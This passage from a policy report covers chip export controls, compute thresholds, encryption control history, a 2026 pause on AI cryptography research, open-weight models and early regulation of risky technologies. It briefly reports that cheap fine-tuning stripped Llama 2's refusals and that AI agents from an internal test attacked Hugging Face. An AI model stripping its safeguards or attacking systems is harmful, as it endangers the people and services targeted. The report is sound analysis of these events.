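| December 2024 | tighter | controls extend to high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| January 2025 | tighter on paper | the AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing, to start in May |
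| April 2025 | tighter | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China its H20 chip |
| May 2025 | looser | the Commerce Department says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | looser | H20 sales may resume, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government |
| January 2026 | looser | President Trump approves sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance |
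| November 2026 | tighter | new rules cover overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

Like early bans on fentanyl variants, the 2022 rule could be avoided by altering the product. It applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links, kept the processing speed, and legally sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Commerce Department took a year to close the loophole.

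Renting chips was a larger gap in the controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could use them over the internet, in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips these countries could import. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but did not formally rescind or replace it for eighteen months. In that time, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

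The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to it, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes two main changes. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. Exporters anywhere also need one if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing such compute have 90 days to get a licence.

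"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, has a score of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of full speed, which is typical for large training runs, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The limit therefore allows research and small models but not a frontier training run.

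The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Morrison Foerster calls this the "commercial recommender" exception, which suggests that it covers software for recommending products and videos. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's leading AI developers, also run shopping and video platforms. Enforcing the exception requires knowing whether a given chip is being used to recommend videos or to train a language model, which is the difficulty Koonin described.

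### What the controls have achieved

China has far less AI compute than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have had reason to keep quiet about their machines.

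Chinese factories have not filled the gap. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, has no EUV machines, so it exposes each layer several times on older ones, which is slower and spoils more chips. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on technology controls in government, later estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's output would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. News agencies reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip.

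Export controls have affected Chinese models much less than Chinese chip supplies. Epoch AI found at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which is good evidence that the controls hurt. But Chinese developers can shorten the lag by reading published research, training on the outputs of leading models, and renting or smuggling compute, even if Chinese chip factories don't catch up.

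### Smuggling, and the Megaspeed case

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about this trade. A server holding eight chips fits on a pallet and gives off no radiation, and a customs officer can't tell from inspecting it where it will end up.

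By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged seventeen people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement from the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). One indictment accuses three people of conspiring to divert servers assembled in the United States (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chips also move through companies that look domestic. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

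The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Its revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024, while its assets grew about ninetyfold to almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

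Accounts of what happened next differ. According to the joint statement, the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. The New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its own inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). Both accounts could be true. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was frustrated that Commerce had delayed restricting chip exports to Megaspeed (Mascaro and Jalonick (2026), in *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*).

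The case became a scandal for a more personal reason. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not a relative and whom American officials believed to be a Chinese spy. China denies having tried to entrap him. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, and Trump took credit for the decision, as Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, report.

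It is unclear whether Megaspeed broke the law. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had sent chips to China, and it says Alice Huang left in August 2025 (ABC News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*, 2026). Singapore's police found no offence but barred her from returning (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). On 6 December 2026 the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said his department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang and was still investigating Megaspeed and other companies (Stanciuc, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*, 2026).

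Slow lawmaking explains little of this. Officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, and Commerce could have restricted sales to it with an "is informed" letter like the one it later sent to Anthropic. The overseas data centre rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned, and Commerce said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The department that already has a power can be the least willing to use it, particularly when the main supplier is among the world's most valuable companies and has the President's support.

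### How a fixed threshold wears out

Compute limits also weaken when nobody breaks them, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose that it takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today to train a model with some dangerous skill, and that a law covers every training run of at least that size. This is the figure in the original FRONTIER Act. Suppose also that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. That is close to the rate that researchers at Epoch AI estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023, when the requirement halved about every eight months. After *t* years, the skill takes

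10<sup>26</sup> / 3<sup>*t*</sup> operations

The last column of the table gives the number of H100s that could do the training in 100 days at 40% of full speed.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 360 |

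Within a year, a developer can train the dangerous model while staying well below the legal threshold. After three years and four months, training it takes only 760 chips, the number that the November rule lets an overseas data centre offer Chinese customers without a licence. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, it would reach 760 chips in nineteen months.

DeepSeek-V3's published size and training data imply that training it took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the AI Act's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about six times as many, yet V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most tests. These figures suggest that the computation needed to match GPT-4 fell almost threefold each year, even without counting V3's better results.

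A fixed threshold still covers the leading developers, because they put the savings into larger runs. It misses companies that match the leaders' results a year or two later at a fraction of the cost. This gap matters because a skill that was dangerous at the frontier in 2026 will still be dangerous when a small firm can afford it in 2029.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. But the update comes only after somebody has trained the more efficient model. Each update also covers more organisations, and a threshold that falls by two thirds a year would soon apply to universities and ordinary software companies.

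Training compute also explains less of what a model can do than it once did. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have increasingly come from work after the initial training, including letting a model use more compute while answering. A model that stays under a training limit may therefore do much more than regulators expected once its owner gives it time to reason. This weakens training thresholds more than it weakens control over the chips themselves, because running thousands of agents at once still takes many chips. However, a lone attacker needs far fewer, as the low cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy showed.

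Developers can also split a training run between sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. The training took roughly 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup>, so it does not show that developers could train a frontier model this way. The November rule is meant to cover split training by counting data centres together if they are networked to work as one. A customer who rented from several unrelated companies might still escape notice, because each company would see only its own part.

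### How chips score as a chokepoint

| Condition | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Necessary | Strong for training frontier models, weak for running a model that somebody has published |
| No ready substitute | Moderate: Chinese chips are scarcer and slower, but better algorithms can take the place of chips |
| Few suppliers | Strong for EUV machines, fabrication and memory, weak for resellers and cloud companies |
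| Visible or countable | Moderate: factories and large data centres are conspicuous, but servers are easy to ship under a false label and rented use is hard to see |

Chips are a better chokepoint than synthetic DNA, mainly because so few companies can make them. They are a worse one than fissile material because the number a developer needs to reach a given level of capability keeps shrinking. For decades the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which a state could make a bomb. If that amount had fallen by two thirds every year, inspectors would have been looking for less than a gram within ten years.

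A chip control therefore gives a government time, and how much depends on the danger. The government may have many years if it wants to stop a rival from running millions of AI workers, because that takes enormous numbers of chips, but only two or three years if it wants to keep a particular skill from everybody.

### Slowing a rival and making AI safer

The American controls aim to limit the compute Chinese companies can use for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes. This is a different goal from making AI safer, although politicians often defend the controls as if the two were the same.

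Export controls can delay the second developer of a dangerous model but not the first. Even if the controls worked perfectly and the Chinese lag grew from seven months to two years, an American company would still build the first model past the harm threshold just as soon. Mythos 5 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from American companies that had bought their chips legally.

A delay can still make people safer. It limits the number of companies that can build such a model, so regulators have fewer to watch. It gives defenders longer to fix their software before anyone can download a similar model, which matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese. A country with a two-year lead can also use some of that time for testing, which a country only a few months ahead will be afraid to do. But the export rules do not require American developers to use the time that way,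 and a company can just as easily use its lead to build the next model sooner.

The controls could also make safety harder to achieve. A worldwide cap like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would need China's consent, and Chinese officials who have watched the United States use chips to hold their country back may see a cap as another attempt to do so. Controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to build their own supply chain. If they succeed, the chokepoint will no longer be available for any purpose. But export controls are already producing much of what a safety regime would need, such as records of who owns the chips and officials who know how to inspect a data centre.

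The sale of H200s serves neither aim well. It gives Chinese developers more compute and the US government a share of the revenue, with no conditions on what the developers train. Supporters argue that it keeps China dependent on American chips, but that would preserve some leverage only if the US government were prepared to cut off the supply later.

A rule written for safety would apply to a training run because of what it might produce, regardless of who was paying for it. Under the November rule, a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to import 1,000 H100s for a customer based in Shanghai. A qualifying American company could install 100,000 of the same chips nearby without a licence, as long as the exporter reported the shipment, and could use them to train any model it liked.

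## Encryption: control of something that can be copied

Software is harder to stop at a border than chips are, because anyone can send it abroad in seconds, while a chip smuggler has to move a heavy object. Encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it, is the clearest case of a technology that a government tried and failed to control. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, spent more than twenty years trying to limit the software's spread.

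Until the 1970s the NSA had almost no domestic competition in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT turned the idea into a practical system, RSA. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material but still regarded their technique as classified, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Hellman told Communications of the ACM that the agency was "very upset" by publications in a field where it thought it had a monopoly.

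### The agency and the academics

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, giving only a home address. He warned that the society's articles and conferences on cryptography might break arms export law. Stanford's lawyer thought that publishing was legal, but told Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Hellman presented the work that October, and the government took no action. Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's new director, said Meyer had acted alone.

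The government used secrecy orders against inventors. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the Patent Office forbade George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to reveal the principles of an encryption device, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. After protests and press coverage, the office withdrew the order within months.

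The NSA also failed to notice the most important work in time. It reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation and approved one from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history, the proposal was worded so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat".

Inman asked a panel of NSA staff for options, and they offered three: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers to cooperate. A bill modelled on the Atomic Energy Act made no progress because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted less military control over trade and research. The NSA therefore asked researchers to cooperate. From about 1980, authors could send the agency a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal, and they were free to ignore its advice. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved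 with the authors.

Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually well suited to this arrangement. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the work. But the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through as the field grew, and a voluntary system could not have stopped an author determined to publish one.

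Inman later recalled that the reviews lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes them as still in effect and says the NSA had requested only a few changes. Both accounts could be right if the procedure remained in place after most researchers had stopped using it.

The NSA had more influence over technical standards. In the 1970s it persuaded IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and other businesses then used for more than two decades. Most companies preferred an official standard, so the agency could weaken a great deal of encryption without stopping anyone from publishing a better method.

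### Export limits, PGP and the Clipper chip

The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Officials judged strength mainly by the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them all.

| Key length | Possible keys | Most companies could export it from | Public demonstration of an attack |
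|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1992 | 3.5 hours on about 250 workstations, January 1997 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | end of 1998 | 56 hours on a machine costing under $250,000, July 1998 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | January 2000 | none |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that could break 56-bit encryption before the government allowed general exports of it. The 40-bit limit became outdated because computers got faster, much as a compute threshold for AI becomes outdated when algorithms improve.

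Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, made the limit easy to evade. In June 1991 he gave away PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt email strongly. Other people posted it on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann from 1993 until January 1996 and brought no charges, and a conviction would not have removed the copies already made. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code, the text that programmers write, as a printed book. The export rules did not cover books, so a reader in Europe could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

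In April 1993 the White House tried instead to let people have strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. AT&T had announced an encrypted telephone for the mass market, and officials feared it would defeat lawful wiretaps. They proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with a secret NSA algorithm, while two government agencies each held half of each chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

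Virtually all the written comments opposed the plan, as the National Research Council notes, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access. The chip used a code only 16 bits long to check the data that investigators needed, so a user could forge data that passed the check by trying about 65,000 possibilities, which took around 40 minutes. Criminals had little need for this method, because they could legally buy a different product. Few private customers bought the chip.

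### Why the export rules fell

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him that he needed an arms export licence, and in 1995 he sued. The next year a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and then that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government changed the rules. From January 2000 companies could export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after one technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government.

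The retreat has five common explanations: code is easy to copy, courts treated it as speech, foreign companies also sold encryption, commerce needed it, and experts did not share the government's view of the danger.

The ease of copying explains why encryption software spread despite the controls, but not why the controls ended when they did. People could copy PGP in 1991, yet the government kept its rules for more than eight years afterwards.

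The courts pressured the government but did not force it to act. Judges in Washington and Ohio had sided with the government in similar cases, and the appeals court's opinion in Bernstein's case had no legal force once the court withdrew it. The opinion also concerned only source code, while the new rules freed the finished products that companies wanted to sell.

Foreign competition mattered more. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so a foreign bank that could not buy strong encryption from an American company could often buy it elsewhere. But foreign suppliers could take sales from American companies only because customers had begun to want encryption. Inman recalled that in the 1970s the only buyers apart from governments were drug dealers. Two decades later banks, shops and hospitals were sending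 private data over the internet, and more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

Expert opinion had also moved against the government. In 1996 a National Research Council panel concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. According to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, the panel called arms-control law inadequate for an information society and urged Congress to relax the export rules. Thirteen members of the panel had security clearances and had seen the secret evidence that officials often said would change critics' minds.

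Commercial demand is the best-supported explanation, because it changed most between the voluntary reviews of 1980 and the new rules of 2000. It also made the foreign suppliers matter and gave companies a reason to lobby. The experts' conclusions helped by giving politicians a public-interest argument for what industry wanted. Vermeer puts more weight on lost consensus, arguing that control worked while academics accepted the NSA's concerns and failed once businesses felt excluded from decisions. But the early consensus had required researchers to give up very little. These causes are hard to separate in a single case, since many experts changed their minds about encryption because the economy had come to depend on it.

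### What the limits delayed

The controls eventually failed, but for years they kept many people on weaker encryption. In the 1990s the browser company Netscape made a strong version for Americans and a weaker, 40-bit version for most of the rest of the world. Someone abroad who cared about secrecy could download PGP, but most people used whatever came with their software. Vermeer judges that the policy very likely limited the spread of strong encryption worldwide, though not to the motivated users who probably worried the government most. Inman agreed that foreigners had encrypted less than the NSA feared but attributed this to weak demand, so the controls may be only part of the reason.

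The delay also damaged American security. The export rule had led developers to build weak "export-grade" settings into common internet software, and many left them there after the rule ended in 2000. In 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which tricked browsers and websites into using those old settings. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable.

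### The request of 2026

In the 1970s the NSA feared that outsiders would make codes it could not break, and by 2026 it also feared that AI companies would break codes everyone relies on. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this research.

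On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. Reuters then reported, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The report relied on two anonymous sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

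The same sources said the NSA was considering lasting rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot.

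The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people can trust an encryption system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause would therefore deprive defenders of knowledge that an adversary may find anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

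It applies most strongly to post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The government wants everyone to switch to them quickly, so engineers need to know now which versions are sound. Finding further attacks on the older methods would mostly give people another reason to hurry, and the NSA has already told them to. Pausing only the research into those attacks would do less harm than halting all AI research on cryptography.

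### Whether three companies are easier to restrain

The NSA has only a few companies to deal with, but the academic field of the 1970s was small too, so the incentives have changed more than the number of parties involved. Hellman and his colleagues wanted to publish, and universities and newspapers supported them. AI companies already keep much of their research secret, and they saw the government take Anthropic's models off the market in one evening. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several models without telling the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research.

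The companies also share the government's interest in keeping these weaknesses secret, because their own systems depend on the vulnerable encryption. And the secret does not have to last forever. The NSA once wanted to keep strong encryption scarce indefinitely, but a flaw in an old system loses most of its value when people stop using that system. A pause succeeds if

time until a rival finds the flaw > time needed to replace the old encryption

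Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If so, a Chinese laboratory could have a model as good as the best American ones of early December by about March 2027, before many of the replacements are complete. If the lag is seven months, the average Epoch AI has measured, it would take until July. A rival would also have to devote enough computing power to the problem, and export controls on chips make that harder. But the American models found the weaknesses some time before December, so part of the head start has already gone. Replacing encryption also does not protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded.

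Asking a few laboratories to hold back is therefore more feasible than restraining academics was, but only for months. The value of that delay depends on how fast banks, hospitals and governments change their encryption.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is a file of numbers, called parameters, that anyone can download and copy. It can run on a private computer without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot turn it off, and nobody has a complete list of who has a copy. A government can order a website to delete the file, as it could once have ordered websites to delete PGP, but the copies on other computers would keep working.

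Users can also remove the developer's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on extra training for Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, and it stopped refusing most harmful requests. If someone later finds a dangerous capability in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company in April 2026. If hacking skill spreads as fast as general ability, an open-weight model could have matched that result by July, or by November if it lagged by seven months, as Chinese models do. The lag on a particular skill can be much longer or shorter than the average. Still, an order to withdraw a model gains only the time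 it takes someone else to publish a similar one.

Businesses are beginning to depend on these models, as they came to depend on encryption. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. The difficulty is partly technical, but each company that builds a product on a free model also gains a reason to oppose limits on the next one.

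### What remains controllable after release

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues that because AI models are easy to copy, governments should regulate how people use AI but not its development. Howard reasons that a model only turns some numbers into others and cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. Howard also argues that licensing development would concentrate power in a few companies, and that people could steal the models anyway. Howard would instead secure sensitive places such as laboratories and require people to disclose when they connect AI to critical infrastructure.

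The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for this view, because it came from an internal test that rules for customers and products would not have covered. Theft is also a weaker argument against licensing than it seems, because it gives a model to one group of thieves rather than to everyone, as publication does. But Howard is right that rules about use become more important once a model is public, because it is too late to control the model at an earlier stage.

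Some inputs remain controllable too. PGP ran on a home computer, whereas Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, so a user needs at least thirteen H100 chips to hold them in memory. Most people would have to rent those chips, and a government can require cloud companies to know their customers and report suspected attacks. This control weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within about a year.

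Governments can also restrict other things that an attacker needs. An attacker who learns from a model how to build a virus still needs the DNA, and a model that finds flaws in software is less useful once the software's owners have fixed them. These measures can work without the cooperation of the person who holds a copy of the model.

Institutions can act most effectively before publication, and China has most of the power to do so for the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source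 exports.

The exemption reflects the fact that a published model cannot be recalled. Licensing could still let officials control the next model before anyone has downloaded it. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse, so it may seldom refuse a license. If it did refuse, it could cut off much of the world's supply of new high-end open-weight models, which no American law can do.

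## Intervening early or late

An official who decides whether to license an unpublished AI model has to guess what people will do with it. Once they have done it, the copies are out of reach. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University in England described the general problem, which scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. It has two halves:

- an information problem: nobody can easily predict a technology's effects until it is highly developed and in wide use
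- a power problem: by then the technology is entrenched, and controlling or changing it is difficult

Or, as Collingridge put it, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

The two halves have different causes. The information problem depends on whether people can learn about the effects without waiting for them, for example from theory or from a similar technology. The power problem depends on who would lose from a restriction. An institution can act before a technology becomes entrenched if

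time until the evidence convinces + response time < time until entrenchment

Predicting a technology's effects early does not always allow institutions to control it. The NSA foresaw in the 1970s how public encryption would affect its work, but it lost control of the technology once banks and shops needed the software. Institutions can sometimes restrict a technology that is already in wide use. Refrigerators everywhere contained CFCs when governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, but manufacturers could sell substitutes. Intervention is easier when people can predict the harm early and few of them would lose much from a ban.

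### Blinding lasers

In the 1980s and early 1990s, several armies were developing portable lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes from a kilometre or more away. Sweden pressed for a ban, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held meetings of experts from 1989 to 1991, but the United States opposed a ban. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered the ZM-87 laser at arms fairs, advertising that it could injure eyes two to three kilometres away.

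The US government changed its position that September. On 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser system that autumn. The protocol took effect in July 1998 and now has more than 100 parties. China reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 in 2000, after producing about two dozen.

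Lack of information was not much of a problem, because doctors already knew from accidents what a laser does to a retina. The power problem could have been serious, because armies relied on lasers that can blind people to measure distances and guide bombs. The negotiators avoided it by exempting blindness that is a side effect of legitimate military use, which made the ban acceptable but narrow. A laser designed to disable a tank's sights remains legal even though it may blind the gunner looking through them.

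No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since then. The protocol may explain little of this, because it has no inspections and the weapons were never very attractive. The lasers need a clear line of sight, goggles can block known wavelengths, and every air force had reason to fear for its own pilots. Still, it is easier to persuade an army to give up a prototype than a weapon its soldiers depend on.

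### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life, which nobody can do yet. The biologist Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the warning, had previously worked towards a mirror cell. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how researchers in other countries took up the issue.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. The scientists' reasoning goes roughly as follows:

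1. Immune systems work largely by fitting molecules together. Immune cells also have to cut up a microbe's proteins to produce most kinds of antibody, and their enzymes would probably fail to cut mirror proteins.
2. The same mismatch could protect the bacterium from many antibiotics and from the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria.
3. It could not digest most natural food, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left- or right-handed form, so it might still grow.
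4. If it escaped, it could therefore spread through people, livestock, crops and wild species with little to stop it.

Nobody can test the whole argument against mirror life without building a mirror organism, but its parts rest on ordinary biochemistry. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that experts put the lead time at 10 to 30 years. No research group is known to be trying to build such an organism, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

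It is difficult to decide where to stop the research. Mirror versions of single molecules could make good drugs, because they last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses. Other biologists want to assemble an ordinary cell from scratch, for reasons unrelated to mirror life. According to Ireland, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned at the end of 2025 that such work might inadvertently make a mirror cell possible. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board pointed out that laboratories had already built mirror enzymes able to copy mirror genetic material. The major missing part is a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins. Banning only finished mirror cells would leave every earlier step legal, but banning mirror ribosomes would take a useful tool away from drug developers.

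There was still no binding worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life in 2026. A UNESCO committee has recommended a precautionary one, and some scientists are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions (Cara, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, 2026). But scientists disagree about a ban, and no government has yet passed a law against it (Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). A RAND study from August found that people recognise mirror biology as a governance problem but have made no concerted effort to govern it (summarised in Society Speaks, *Mirror Biology Research*, 2026).

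The firmest measure so far is the US government's July 2026 ban on federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban is one sentence in a footnote to a policy about a much older dispute. It came sooner than some people expected. Around the start of 2026, participants in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* put the chance that the United States, the EU or Britain would bring mirror biology under dual-use oversight by the end of 2030 at about 45%. The ban is only partial because it covers the organisms but not the molecules that lead to them.

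### Gain-of-function research

That dispute concerns gain-of-function research, which alters a microbe so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of people with confirmed infections but very rarely passed between people. The US government had helped fund both projects.

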